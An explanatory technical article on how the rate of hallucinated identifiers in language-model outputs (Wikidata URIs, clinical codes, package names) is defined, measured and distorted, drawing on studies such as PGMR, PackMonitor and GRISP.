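# Hallucinated identifiers in language-model outputs: how the rate is defined and measured

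## Identifiers, knowledge bases and the ways a reference can be wrong

A hallucinated identifier is an identifier in a language model's output that has the right form but is absent from the collection it should come from. Language models write identifiers when people use them to query databases, code medical records or write software that installs packages. These errors are unusually easy to test for because the valid identifiers form a list, and a program can check each identifier against it without judging meaning. The hallucination rate is the share of identifiers that fail this lookup. It depends on which identifiers a researcher extracts, which list they check against and what they include in the denominator. A lookup cannot detect identifiers that exist but refer to the wrong thing.

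### Entries, triples and queries

A knowledge base is a maintained collection of entries, each with its own identifier. Wikidata, the free database that the Wikimedia Foundation runs alongside Wikipedia, is a knowledge base with more than 123 million entries as of October 2026. Other examples are SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary of clinical terms, and the registry of Python packages, where the identifier is the package's name.

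A knowledge graph is a knowledge base structured as a network, where nodes stand for things and edges for relations between them. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably, but *An Ecosystem for Personal Knowledge Graphs* (2023) treats "knowledge base" as the more general one, as we do here. Each edge is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (*Battleship Potemkin*, film editor, Sergei Eisenstein).

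A name doesn't reliably identify a node, because several things can share it. Wikidata has two entries called "Elvis Presley", one for the singer (Q303) and one for an album (Q610926). Wikidata therefore gives every thing an identifier made of the letter Q and a number, and every relation one made of the letter P and a number, as its *Glossary* explains. Each also has a Uniform Resource Identifier (URI), the standard form of identifier in a knowledge graph, which looks like a web address and ends in the Q or P number. Eisenstein's number is Q8003, and other databases can reuse it to show that their entries refer to the same man, as the book-sharing site Inventaire does on its page *Sergei Eisenstein*.

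SPARQL is the standard language for querying knowledge graphs. Sharma, Pal and Zouaq (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Language Model-based SPARQL Query Generation Using Post-Generation Memory Retrieval*, illustrate it with a question about the films that Eisenstein edited. With Wikidata's capital letters restored and the variable renamed, their query is:

```
SELECT DISTINCT ?film WHERE {
  ?film wdt:P1040 wd:Q8003 .
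  ?film wdt:P31 wd:Q11424 .
}
```

The word with the question mark is a variable, a blank for the database to fill. The prefix `wd:` abbreviates the long first part of the URI for a thing, and `wdt:` does the same for a relation. Each of the two inner lines is a triple with a blank in it. The first matches anything whose film editor (P1040) is Eisenstein (Q8003), and the second matches anything that is an instance of (P31) a film (Q11424). The database returns whatever satisfies both. W3C's *SPARQL 1.2 Query Language* (2026), the web standards body's current draft, allows a query to have no solutions, one or several, so an empty result is a valid answer and the database need not flag it as a problem.

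### Opaque and readable identifiers

A Wikidata identifier such as Q8003 is opaque, because nothing in its characters indicates that it refers to a Soviet film director. DBpedia, a knowledge graph that draws its content from Wikipedia, uses readable identifiers, such as `Douglas_Adams` for the entity with the Wikidata identifier Q42. Package names are also readable.

Thalhammer (2024), in *Cool URIs for FAIR Knowledge Graphs*, a guide for people who publish such data, favors opaque identifiers, mainly because names change. When the Republic of Macedonia became North Macedonia in 2019, DBpedia's identifier for the country contained the old name. Its maintainers could keep the identifier and mislead human readers, or create a new one and break the links of everyone who relied on the old one. In early 2021 they created a new identifier and redirected the old address to it. Wikidata, whose identifiers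 are opaque, would only have had to edit a label. Readable identifiers also tie an entry to one language. Báez Santamaría et al. (2022), in *Access to care*, report that DBpedia's language-dependent identifiers have led to inconsistent values for the same item across its language versions.

Opaque identifiers suit the maintainers but are a handicap for a language model. No rule leads from "Sergei Eisenstein" to 8003, so a model without a lookup tool has to reproduce the pairing from its weights, as Sharma and colleagues point out. A model can often work out a readable identifier, since DBpedia's name for a person is usually the person's name with underscores. But it can also produce a name that follows the convention and identifies nothing. A program that installs packages runs into the same problem when a model joins two sensible words into the name of a package that nobody has published.

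A language model can invent an identifier because it writes one token (a short string of characters) at a time, selecting each according to how probable it is after the preceding text. After `wd:Q` a digit is probable, and after a few digits either another digit or a space. Unless a developer adds a lookup, the model doesn't check Wikidata's list of entries as it writes, so it can produce a well-formed number that Wikidata never assigned. A classifier instead scores the entries on a fixed list and returns the one with the highest score, so its answer may be wrong but is always on the list.

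*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested three general-purpose models and a specialised system on the same task, attaching SNOMED CT codes to phrases in hospital discharge summaries. When the general-purpose models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all since superseded) wrote codes unaided, between 11% and 19% of the codes did not exist in the current US release. The specialised system, KIRI, matches phrases against a dictionary and produced no nonexistent codes. However, its precision was about 77%, so roughly a quarter of its answers disagreed with the benchmark's annotations.

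In another condition, the same three models had to choose from five candidate codes supplied for each phrase. This is a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which looked-up entries are added to the model's prompt before it writes. Nonexistent codes almost disappeared, with none from GPT-5.2 and one from each of the two Claude models. I think those two codes show that a list in the prompt makes copying very likely but doesn't rule out other outputs.

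The two stray codes are consistent with how the model generates text. A list in the prompt makes copying very likely, but the model still writes its answer token by token and can produce a code that is not on the list.

### Four outcomes for one identifier

Replacing Eisenstein's number in the query, and leaving the rest alone, gives the four cases that any check has to deal with.

| Written in place of Eisenstein | What Wikidata has there | Outcome | Films returned |
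|---|---|---|---|
| `wd:Q8003` | Sergei Eisenstein | right | those he edited |
| `wd:Q800300000` | nothing | nonexistent | none |
| `wd:Q937` | Albert Einstein | existing but wrong | none |
| the old number of a duplicate entry for Eisenstein | a redirect to Q8003 | retired | usually none |

The nonexistent number is well-formed, since Wikidata's format is only a Q followed by digits. Wikidata assigns numbers by counting upwards, and the count is far below 800 million. Such a number is a hallucinated identifier in the strict sense, and Sharma and colleagues use a measure called URI Hallucination to detect it.

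Q937 is a wrong but existing identifier. Here the query happens to return nothing, because Einstein edited no films. If the model had written the identifier of some other film editor, the database would have returned that editor's films, with no sign of the error. How often a made-up identifier matches a real entry depends on density, the share of well-formed identifiers in a given range that are assigned.

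The duplicate in the last row is hypothetical, but Wikidata's editors routinely merge two entries for the same thing and turn the surplus number into a redirect. Q18511155, once an entry for the category "1911 in Morocco", now redirects to Q9404406. *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues, 2021) reports more than 2 million such redirects in the database's weekly copies from 2014 to early 2021. A bot usually rewrites the triples that used the old number, so a query with that number tends to match nothing even though the number still refers to the right man.

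Clinical codes go out of use as well. In the experiment by Born and colleagues, between 3% and 5% of the codes the models wrote unaided were real but inactive. Choosing codes from a list doesn't prevent this if the list is old. Amazon's Comprehend Medical produced no nonexistent codes, but about 3.5% of the codes it returned were inactive.

Outputting a retired identifier is a different kind of mistake from inventing one, because the retired identifier was once correct and a redirect can often repair it. Publishers can make this difference visible through their web servers' response codes. Thalhammer recommends 301 for an identifier that has moved, 410 for one that its owner has withdrawn, and 404 only for one that has never existed. If a publisher deletes old entries without trace, someone checking an identifier cannot tell whether it was retired or invented.

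The table also shows why running the query is a poor substitute for checking its identifiers. Three different faults produce an empty result, and so does a correct query about someone who edited no films.

The other three identifiers in the query can fail in the same ways. If P26 (spouse) replaces P1040, for example, every identifier still exists, but the query searches for films whose spouse is Eisenstein.

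### Early distinctions between invented and misused items

Soon after language models began to write code and queries, researchers separated made-up identifiers from real ones used wrongly, though they drew the line in different places. In *Gorilla*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied API calls, lines of code that invoke ready-made functions. The calls in their benchmark load machine-learning models from three public collections. They parsed each call into a syntax tree, a diagram of its parts, and checked the parts that identify the model against a database of 1,645 known calls. They counted a call that matched nothing in the database as a hallucination, "an entirely imagined tool", and a call to a real tool that was wrong for the task as an error.

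The two kinds of failure varied separately. On the TorchHub collection, GPT-4 at that time hallucinated in about 37% of cases and made other errors in 25%. On TensorFlow Hub, the figures were 79% and 3%. Combining them into a single failure rate would have given 61% for TorchHub and 82% for TensorFlow Hub, hiding the fact that almost all the TensorFlow Hub failures were hallucinations.

This definition treats anything missing from the researchers' database as nonexistent, which is reliable only if the database is nearly complete. For Hugging Face, the third collection, the database held 925 of about 200,000 models. Patil and colleagues therefore dropped the full match there for every system except their own, and checked only whether the call was in the right domain.

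Lo, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *On Exploring the Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs*, had models complete triples from DBpedia and divided the failures into content and ontology hallucinations. Their example of a content hallucination is a triple that falsely makes Kate Winslet the spouse of Jamie Foxx. Their example of an ontology hallucination gives Jamie Foxx as the location of the town of Reading, although DBpedia requires a location to be a place. Every identifier in both examples exists, so these are misused items in the terms used here, and an existence check would pass them all.

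Elsewhere in the same paper, ChatGPT does invent an item. It produced "Tomb Raider: Original Motion Picture Soundtrack", a natural title that has no entry in DBpedia, where the item is `Tomb_Raider_(soundtrack)`. Lo and colleagues did not put such cases in a separate category, and one of their two scores does not register them. Their strict score required the triple to be in DBpedia under the same names. Their lenient score required only that the answer be factually correct, so `bornIn` could replace DBpedia's `birthPlace`. When GPT-4 had to supply the missing relation, it reached 49% on the strict score and 90% on the lenient one. Part of that gap comes from true facts that DBpedia lacks, and part from synonyms, which a person would understand but which make a query fail.

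Born and colleagues (2026) distinguish alignment errors, which are valid codes for the wrong concept, from hallucinations, which are fabricated codes. Patil and colleagues drew a similar distinction.

### From an output to a rate

Measuring the rate takes four steps. First, a program extracts every identifier from the output, such as the four in the Eisenstein query. It then checks each one against a reference set, the list of identifiers that count as existing. Next, the researcher sorts the identifiers that failed the check, separating invented ones from retired ones and formatting errors. Finally, the researcher decides whether to count identifiers or whole queries, and calculates the rate. If a model writes the Eisenstein query with the hallucinated identifier Q800300000 as one of the four, the rate is 25% counted by identifier and 100% counted by query.

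## The share of queries that contain a nonexistent URI

Sharma and colleagues define URI Hallucination as the percentage of queries with at least one hallucinated URI. A URI is hallucinated if it does not exist in "the knowledge base memory", a lookup table of URIs that they built for the study. URI Hallucination is therefore an output-level rate, with the lookup table as its reference set. They first posted the study in February 2025 and published the final version in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference.

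For N queries, let U_i be the set of URIs in query i, and let M be the set of URIs in the memory. Then:

```
URI Hallucination = 100% × (h_1 + h_2 + ... + h_N) / N

h_i = 1  if at least one URI in U_i is not in M
h_i = 0  otherwise
```

A query with one nonexistent URI counts the same as a query with four. This makes sense for queries, because a triple with a nonexistent URI matches nothing, and one such triple is usually enough to make the result wrong. Longer queries give a model more chances to produce a nonexistent URI, so a dataset with long queries can have a higher rate even if the model's error rate per URI is no higher. An empty output contains no URIs, so it has h_i = 0 but still counts towards N, which means a model can lower its rate by not answering.

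### The experiment

The larger of the two datasets, LC-QuAD 2.0, has about 30,000 questions about Wikidata, each paired with a correct SPARQL query. The original split uses 21,000 questions for training, 3,000 for validation and 6,000 for testing, and the test queries can reuse URIs from the training queries. Sharma and colleagues added an "unknown URI" split, in which each of the 3,000 test queries needs at least one URI that never occurs in training. The other dataset, QALD-10, has only 412 training and 394 test questions, but its queries are more complex.

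Here the models received only the question, as they would from an ordinary user, and had one attempt to answer it. Many earlier systems received "tagged" questions, which came with the URIs they needed. Some earlier studies also generated several queries per question and kept the first that returned something, which hides many failures.

The three models were Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's T5-Small, which has only 60 million parameters. Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned T5-Small and Llama, training them further on the datasets' questions and queries. They did not fine-tune GPT-4o and instead put 25 examples in its prompt.

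The study compares three ways of producing a query. In direct generation, the model writes the whole query, including the URIs, without looking anything up. In RAG, a search program first finds the ten URIs whose labels are most similar to the question and adds them to the prompt. In PGMR (post-generation memory retrieval), the method Sharma and colleagues propose, the model writes names in place of URIs, and a program then replaces each name with a URI from the memory.

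### Results for direct generation and RAG

For GPT-4o on the original split of LC-QuAD 2.0, URI Hallucination was 81.02% with direct generation, 4.88% with RAG, which added ten suggested URIs to the prompt, and 0.01% with PGMR.

The example RAG prompt in Sharma and colleagues' paper suggests why some hallucination remained. The question asks for voice actresses of *South Park* who are also singers. The suggestions include the series and the relation "voice actor", which the query needs, but also several people and a relation for an identifier on a voice-acting website, which it doesn't. None is for "singer" or for a person's occupation, so the model has to supply those identifiers itself. Such gaps are hard to avoid because the search runs on the question as a whole, before anyone has worked out which things the query must name.

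An earlier version of the paper, which did not yet include RAG, gives the rate for every model and dataset:

| Model and method | LC-QuAD 2.0, original | LC-QuAD 2.0, unknown URI | QALD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small, direct | 27.75% | 61.66% | 66.50% |
| T5-Small, PGMR | 0.38% | 4.63% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct | 89.84% | 91.01% | 96.14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PGMR | 0.01% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, direct | 81.81% | 86.17% | 83.76% |
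| GPT-4o, PGMR | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The final version's figures differ a little. For direct generation on the original split, they are 81.02% for GPT-4o, as above, and 30.02% for T5-Small.

T5-Small has the lowest rates for direct generation even though it is by far the smallest model. This is probably because it went through the LC-QuAD 2.0 training questions 150 times and could memorise URIs that reappeared in the test. Its rate more than doubled on the unknown-URI split, where it could not have memorised every URI it needed.

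### A memory much smaller than Wikidata

The choice of memory also favours T5-Small. The memory holds only the URIs that occur in the dataset, so the definition, taken literally, counts a real Wikidata entry as hallucinated if no query in the dataset uses it. For example, if no question in LC-QuAD 2.0 concerned the album *Elvis Presley*, a model that wrote the album's Wikidata number, Q610926, would be hallucinating by this measure.

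If each of the roughly 30,000 queries in LC-QuAD 2.0 contributed four URIs that no other query used, the memory would hold only 120,000 URIs, about 0.1% of Wikidata's 123 million entries. Wikidata numbers its entries in sequence, so a wrong number of ordinary length has a good chance of belonging to a real entry. Many of the URIs that contributed to GPT-4o's 81% may therefore identify real entries unrelated to the question.

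Real Wikidata entries from outside the dataset would still be mistakes in nearly every case. The memory contains every URI in the gold answers, so a URI outside it cannot be part of the recorded query, and only an unusual alternative query could need it. The 81% is therefore reasonable evidence that GPT-4o could not recall Wikidata's numbers, but weak evidence about how often it wrote numbers that Wikidata has never assigned, because the rate also counts real entries from outside the dataset.

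The small memory also affects comparisons between models. Fine-tuning on LC-QuAD 2.0 trains a model to write the URIs that are common in that dataset, all of which are in the memory. When such a model writes a wrong URI, it is often another one from the dataset, so it passes the check. GPT-4o was given only 25 examples, so its wrong URIs can come from anywhere in Wikidata and usually fail the check. The gap between 30% for T5-Small and 81% for GPT-4o partly reflects whether their wrong URIs were in the memory. A check against all of Wikidata could only lower both rates, and it would probably lower GPT-4o's more.

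### Measurements from 2026

T5, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o are now old models. Work from 2026 on other kinds of identifier gives some idea of how newer models behave, but none of it repeats this experiment with Wikidata.

*Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) reports an experiment with SQL, the standard language for databases made of tables. In one condition, the model got questions but no description of the database, so it had to guess the names of tables and columns. Of 500 queries, 488 failed to run. A manual check of 50 failures found 41 with a table or column that did not exist, such as `ORDERS_SUMMARY` where the database has `ORDERS`. Another seven put a real column in the wrong table, and two used the wrong dialect of SQL. If those 50 are typical of the failures, about 400 of the 500 queries (80%) contained an invented name.

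That is close to GPT-4o's figure for Wikidata, but the models faced different tasks. Wikidata's identifiers are public and a model may have seen them in training, whereas nobody had told the SQL model which database it was querying. The SQL failures were also easier to notice, because the Oracle database in this experiment returned an error for an unknown table, while a SPARQL database returns an empty result for an unknown URI.

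Package names produce far lower rates. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, asked five models for code nearly 200,000 times and checked the packages they named against the live Python and JavaScript registries. Between 2.15% and 3.39% of the responses named at least one nonexistent package. The models, which include Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini, date from October 2025 to March 2026 or slightly earlier, and most have since been replaced. Package names are readable, which probably explains much of the difference from the Wikidata rates.

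Churilov's results also show how refusals can distort a rate that counts outputs. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest share of responses with a nonexistent package, 2.15%, but it declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. Excluding those prompts raises its rate to 3.1%, the third lowest of the five models. Its share of all package mentions that were hallucinated was the highest of the five.

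For opaque identifiers, the nearest recent evidence comes from Born and colleagues' study of clinical codes. When newer models wrote codes unaided, the ones they invented clustered around abbreviations for routine blood measurements, such as MCV and RDW. Born and colleagues report percentages of codes, not of documents, so their figures cannot be compared with GPT-4o's 81% without conversion.

### How PGMR works

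PGMR gives the language model only the part of the task it does well. A model that cannot produce Eisenstein's identifier can still write his name in the right place in a query.

To teach a model this, Sharma and colleagues rewrite the queries in the training data. They replace each URI with a placeholder that contains the label and a description of the thing, between two special markers. The fine-tuned models train on the rewritten queries, and GPT-4o sees them as examples in its prompt. For the question about Eisenstein's films, the model should then write something like this, with square brackets here in place of the markers:

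```
SELECT DISTINCT ?film WHERE {
  ?film [film editor: person who edits the film]
        [Sergei Eisenstein: Soviet film director] .
  ?film [instance of: class that the item belongs to]
        [film: work made of moving images] .
}
```

The description separates things that share a name, such as the two entries called "Elvis Presley".

A second program, the retriever, then fills in the URIs. It turns the text of each placeholder into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar texts have similar embeddings. The memory stores an embedding for each of its URIs, made the same way from the URI's label and description. For each placeholder, the retriever finds the closest stored embedding and puts the corresponding URI into the query.

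RAG and PGMR both search a collection of URIs. RAG searches once, using the whole question, before the model writes the query, and the model may ignore or miscopy the results. PGMR searches separately for each part of the query after the model has decided what each part should refer to, so the model never handles the numbers in the URIs.

### Rates that are zero by construction

The retriever can only return URIs from M, and URI Hallucination only counts URIs outside M. So h_i is 0 by construction for any query whose URIs all come from the retriever, however bad the query is. A program that filled each placeholder with a random entry from the memory would also score 0%.

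The few nonzero figures for PGMR must therefore come from URIs that did not pass through the retriever. For example, a model might write a number directly, or leave out a marker so that the program doesn't recognise the placeholder. This would fit the earlier version's table, where T5-Small, the weakest model, has the only PGMR rate above 1%.

PGMR prevents invented URIs, which is valuable to users. But the drop from 81.02% to 0.01% does not show that PGMR finds the right URIs, which requires other measures. The same applies to other systems that take their identifiers from the list later used as the reference set.

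*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restricts the Python package names that a model can write after the command `pip install`. A program watches the output for that command. Then, before the model chooses each token of the name, the program sets the probability of a token to zero unless it could continue into one of the 706,618 names in the registry. The model can end the name only when it has written a complete name from the registry.

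PackMonitor was tested on five models from 2023 and 2024. It reduced the share of responses that contained a nonexistent package from between 1.8% and 11.6% to zero. On the same task, RAG lowered the rate slightly for some models but raised it from 6.4% to 7.1% for Llama 3. PackMonitor increased the average response time by between 7% and 28%.

Liu and colleagues state that the guarantee depends on a correct and complete list. It also covers only names that follow `pip install`, so a model can still invent a package elsewhere, such as in a file that lists a program's requirements. A name on the list may also be the wrong one. Their example of a hallucination is `google-protobuf`, which a model may suggest to someone who wants the Protocol Buffers library. PackMonitor prevents the model from finishing that name, but once the model has written `google-`, it can still finish with any listed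 package that starts that way, even one unrelated to Protocol Buffers.

The PackMonitor experiments don't measure how often this happens. They did test general coding ability, and scores on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, were identical with and without PackMonitor. This was expected because PackMonitor acts only on installation commands, while HumanEval tests whether functions work. The identical scores are therefore little evidence of whether the packages that replaced the invented ones were suitable.

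*GenSPARQL* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a similar guarantee for entities in a knowledge graph. It extends SPARQL so that a query can call a language model for information that the graph lacks. The model returns names, such as those of football players, and the system compares each name with the labels in the graph. If a label is similar enough, the query continues with that entity's identifier, so every identifier that reaches the result this way comes from the graph.

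Wu and colleagues also checked the names before the system looked them up, which Sharma and colleagues did not do. They asked three models for lists of entities, such as the teams in the 2026 World Cup, and found that between 20% and 61% of the names, depending on the model, matched no entity in the graph. Some of these may be real people or teams that are missing from the graph. An existence check on the final identifiers would still give 0%, because the system discards names without a match. The user would see only six entries from a list of ten if four names had no match.

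### Wrong queries without nonexistent URIs

Since a nonexistent URI can't survive PGMR, the question is what takes its place. The results for GPT-4o on QALD-10 allow a fairly exact answer. The test has 394 questions, so the percentages convert into numbers of queries:

| GPT-4o on QALD-10 | RAG | PGMR |
|---|---|---|
| Queries with a URI outside the memory | 45 (11.42%) | 0 (0%) |
| Queries with exactly the right entities | 294 (74.62%) | 258 (65.48%) |
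| Answer F1 | 46.52 | 51.19 |

PGMR eliminated the 45 queries that contained a URI outside the memory, but the number of queries with the wrong set of entities rose from 100 with RAG to 136 with PGMR. Some of the 100 also contained a URI outside the memory, whereas every URI in the 136 was in the memory. Queries with wrong but existing entities therefore became more common, and URI Hallucination does not measure this increase.

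The answers nevertheless improved. Answer F1 compares the query's results with those of the correct query, combining the share of returned results that are correct with the share of correct results that were returned. A perfect score is 100. PGMR may have chosen relations better than RAG did, which the middle row of the table would not show because it covers only entities. F1 also gives credit for partly correct results, whereas the entity score requires the whole set to match. On this test I would choose PGMR over RAG because its F1 is five points higher, not because of the 0%.

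Direct generation also produces many wrong queries that pass the existence check. For T5-Small on the original split of LC-QuAD 2.0, 57.07% of the queries had the wrong set of entities and 30.02% contained a URI outside the memory. So at least 27.05% of the queries (57.07 − 30.02) had the wrong entities but no nonexistent URI. The true share may be higher, because a query can have the right entities and a nonexistent relation.

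In the earlier version of the paper, which scored entities and relations together, T5-Small got the full set of URIs right in only 0.36% of queries in the unknown-URI split, and 61.66% contained a URI outside the memory. The same subtraction leaves 38% of queries in which every URI was in the memory but the set was wrong. Each of these questions required a URI that T5-Small had never seen, and the model seems often to have written familiar ones instead.

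### Refusing when nothing matches

PGMR's retriever returns the closest entry in the memory even when no entry is close. If Eisenstein were missing from the memory, the placeholder for him might get the URI of another Soviet director. The query would run and return that director's films, and URI Hallucination would still be zero.

To address this, Sharma and colleagues set a minimum similarity between a placeholder and its match, and had PGMR refuse to answer when the best match fell below that threshold. They tested it by removing entities from the memory, which made some questions unanswerable. If the threshold is too low, PGMR still substitutes wrong entities, and if it is too high, PGMR refuses questions whose entities are in the memory under slightly different wording. A threshold of around 0.85 gave a workable balance between refusing unsupported questions and answering the others.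 URI Hallucination can't be used to choose the threshold, because it is zero for both a refusal and a wrong substitute.

PGMR still performed well in a related test where irrelevant entries expanded the memory to up to nine times its original size. This is encouraging because a larger memory contains more near-matches that the retriever could confuse with the right entry. However, even nine times the generous estimate of 120,000 URIs would be under 1% of Wikidata, so it is unclear how well PGMR would work with all of Wikidata.

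Wu and colleagues give figures for the same trade-off in GenSPARQL, whose default threshold is also 0.85. Their three models produced names that referred to 145 entities in the graph. At a threshold of 0.9, the system found 79% of these and made no wrong matches. At 0.85, it found 83% and made one wrong match. Below that, precision (the share of matches that were correct) fell to 91% at 0.8, 64% at 0.7 and 7% at 0.5.

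No threshold handles every case, because similar wording does not reliably indicate identical meaning. The World Cup graph uses the label "USA", and at a threshold of 0.85 the system failed to match it with "United States". At 0.8, the system still missed that match and also incorrectly matched "Australia" with "USA".

A system can also use a language model to choose among the candidates. *GRISP* (Walter and Bast, 2026) starts, as PGMR does, with a query that has names in place of URIs. For each name, a search returns up to ten candidates from the knowledge graph, and a fine-tuned model picks one or chooses "None". Walter and Bast sometimes removed the correct candidate during training so that the model would learn when to choose "None". The system also uses the graph to narrow the search. Once it has chosen the film *Pulp Fiction*, for example, it looks for "director" only among the relations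 that Wikidata records for that film. If it reaches a dead end, it goes back and tries another candidate.

GRISP, like PGMR, takes its identifiers from the graph, but its accuracy varies widely between datasets. Its answer F1 was 74.2 on a sample of LC-QuAD 2.0 and 47.6 on QALD-10. *GRASP* (2025) describes an earlier system by the same researchers, in which a large general-purpose model searches the graph and runs trial queries. The model then writes the final query itself, so the lookups alone don't rule out a nonexistent URI. Even so, on the QALD-10 questions that both systems answered, GRASP with GPT-4.1 scored 72.7 and GRISP 44.5, although GRISP was more than three times as fast.

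As a further safeguard, GRISP runs the finished query and tries other candidates if the result is empty. This catches many wrong combinations of real URIs. But when the correct result is empty, GRISP would reject the right query and keep looking for one that returns something.

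## Extracting the identifiers from an output

A program has to extract a list of identifiers from the model's output before it can check them against the reference set. Extraction errors mostly raise the measured hallucination rate. If the program mistakes a stray word or a file path for an identifier, the reference set won't contain it, so it counts as a hallucination. The program can also miss an identifier, which may hide a real hallucination.

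### From a query to a list

Sharma and colleagues print the Eisenstein query in lower case, with `wd:q8003` for `wd:Q8003`. Suppose a model writes it that way, adds a comment and also asks for each film's title:

```
# films edited by Eisenstein (Q8003)
select distinct ?film ?title where {
  ?film wdt:p1040 wd:q8003 .
  ?film wdt:p31 wd:q11424 .
  ?film rdfs:label ?title .
}
```

The model has recalled every number correctly, so the hallucination rate should be 0%.

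A SPARQL parser splits the text according to the language's grammar. It ignores the comment and recognises `?film` and `?title` as variables, which leaves five names: `wdt:p1040`, `wd:q8003`, `wdt:p31`, `wd:q11424` and `rdfs:label`. A strict parser may reject this query because it doesn't declare its prefixes. Wikidata's query service predefines them, so the missing declarations shouldn't count as an error, and the researcher should add them before parsing.

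Next, the program replaces each prefix with the address it stands for. A model may mix full and abbreviated URIs, and this step puts them all in the same form. It also preserves the difference between Wikidata identifiers such as `wd:P1040`, the entry that describes the relation "film editor", and `wdt:P1040`, which links a film to its editor. A query that uses the first in place of the second returns nothing, and a program that discards the prefix and checks only "P1040" can't catch the mistake.

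Letter case also matters. SPARQL ignores case in keywords such as `select`, but it compares URIs character by character, so Wikidata would find nothing for `q8003`. The researcher should capitalise the letter first if the aim is to measure whether the model recalled the number, but not if the aim is to test whether the query works as written.

Each knowledge base needs its own rules for deciding whether two strings are the same identifier. In DBpedia, `dbo:Country` is a class and `dbo:country` is a relation, so a program that lower-cased everything would merge them. Accented letters also need a rule, because `Beyoncé` and `Beyonc%C3%A9` are two encodings of one name. The Python registry is less strict and treats `Scikit_Learn` and `scikit-learn` as the same package.

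The remaining term, `rdfs:label`, isn't a Wikidata identifier. It comes from one of the small standard vocabularies that most knowledge graphs share. Another contains `rdf:type`, which links a thing to its class and can be shortened to `a` in SPARQL. Neither term appears in a list of Wikidata's Q and P numbers. The program can skip such terms, but checking them against their own vocabularies is safer, because a model can also invent terms like `rdfs:name`, which looks plausible but doesn't exist.

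Skipping steps changes the result for this query, although every identifier in it is right:

| What the program does | What it checks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All the steps above | P1040, Q8003, P31, Q11424 | 0% |
| Looks for `rdfs:label` in Wikidata's list | the same four and `rdfs:label` | 20% |
| Does that and also leaves the lower case | all five names as written | 100% |
| Searches the text for a capital Q or P followed by digits | Q8003, from the comment | 0% |

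The last program gets the right rate by luck. It would also have reported 0% if the query itself had contained an invented number.

If an identifier occurs twice, the program should keep both occurrences, since the identifier-level rate counts repetitions. The pipeline in *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026), a paper on package names, removes duplicates from each list before the check, so it can't produce that rate.

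### Other formats and outputs that do not parse

Models often return clinical codes in JSON, a common format for structured data. SNOMED CT codes have up to 18 digits, and many programs round numbers that long. If the model writes a code without quotation marks, the parser may read it as a number and change the last digits, turning a valid code into a nonexistent one. The program should read codes as text.

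Triples that consist of names have a similar weakness. A program that splits `director(Crouching Tiger, Hidden Dragon, Ang Lee)` at the first comma gets a film called "Crouching Tiger" and a director called "Hidden Dragon, Ang Lee".

The detector in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) parses Python code into a syntax tree and keeps the top-level name of each import, so `import numpy.linalg` yields `numpy`. Churilov also parses imports, but finds installation commands by pattern matching and takes only the first package after `pip install`. This misses any invented package listed later in the command.

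Some outputs don't parse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of reducing invented packages. With one of them, 29% of the Rust programs from a small DeepSeek model had syntax errors. Discarding such outputs would remove a large and probably unrepresentative part of the sample. Keeping them with an empty list of identifiers would lower an output-level rate, just as refusals do. Pattern matching can recover many of the identifiers, though it also picks up strings that aren't identifiers. I would use it as a fallback and report the share of unparsed outputs next to the rate.

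### Placeholders and file paths

Models sometimes write a placeholder, such as `your-package-name`, for the user to replace. A placeholder isn't meant to be the name of a real package, so counting it as a hallucination inflates the rate. Churilov's filter removes placeholders, fragments of file paths, and bits of syntax such as the prefix `node:`. It removed 313 of the 2,299 distinct Python names that had looked like hallucinations (14%) and 383 of the 1,146 for JavaScript (33%).

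A placeholder can also pass the check. In *Secure or Suspect?*, Haque, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen code models of five sizes for commands that install packages in the programming language Go, where package names look like web addresses. They counted a package as existing if a web request to its address got a response. When they sorted one model's strings by type, they found that they had counted "your package name" as an existing package because the string was a working address.

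File paths had a much larger effect in the same data. The model, a heavily compressed one with 1.5 billion parameters, produced 7,550 strings that Haque and colleagues treated as package names in tasks based on Stack Overflow questions. Of these, 1,372 were file paths, and they counted every one as hallucinated. Go commands can take a path to code on the user's own machine, so a path needn't refer to a published package. Leaving the paths out would lower the hallucination rate from 63% to about 55%.

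A placeholder can also be a real Wikidata identifier. A model that writes `Q12345` as a dummy number has written the identifier of Count von Count, the vampire from *Sesame Street*, so an existence check will pass it. The program should therefore look for common placeholder patterns before it checks whether identifiers exist. It should count placeholders separately, because a query that contains one still doesn't work.

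### Standard-library modules

Standard library modules such as `os`, `math` and `json` come with Python, so the Python package registry doesn't list them. A program that checks only the registry will therefore treat `import json` as a hallucination.

Djire and colleagues measured the size of this error. They took the 1,000 most popular packages in each of four languages (Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust) and had GPT-4o-mini turn each package's description into a programming task. They then had eight open models answer each task with only a list of packages. The models had 1 to 8 billion parameters, so they are far weaker than current frontier models.

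The reference set combined the names in each registry on March 4, 2026 with the language's standard library. For Python and Ruby, Djire and colleagues also calculated the rates from the registry alone. These are some of the identifier-level rates for Python, across all eight models:

| Method | Registry and standard library | Registry only | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding (the model always picks the most probable token) | 19.3% | 27.4% | 8.1 |
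| Self-Refine (the model revises its own answer) | 19.0% | 28.4% | 9.4 |
| RAG | 11.5% | 14.3% | 2.8 |

The 9.4 points for Self-Refine are the largest difference in the study. In Ruby, the difference was never more than 2.5 points.

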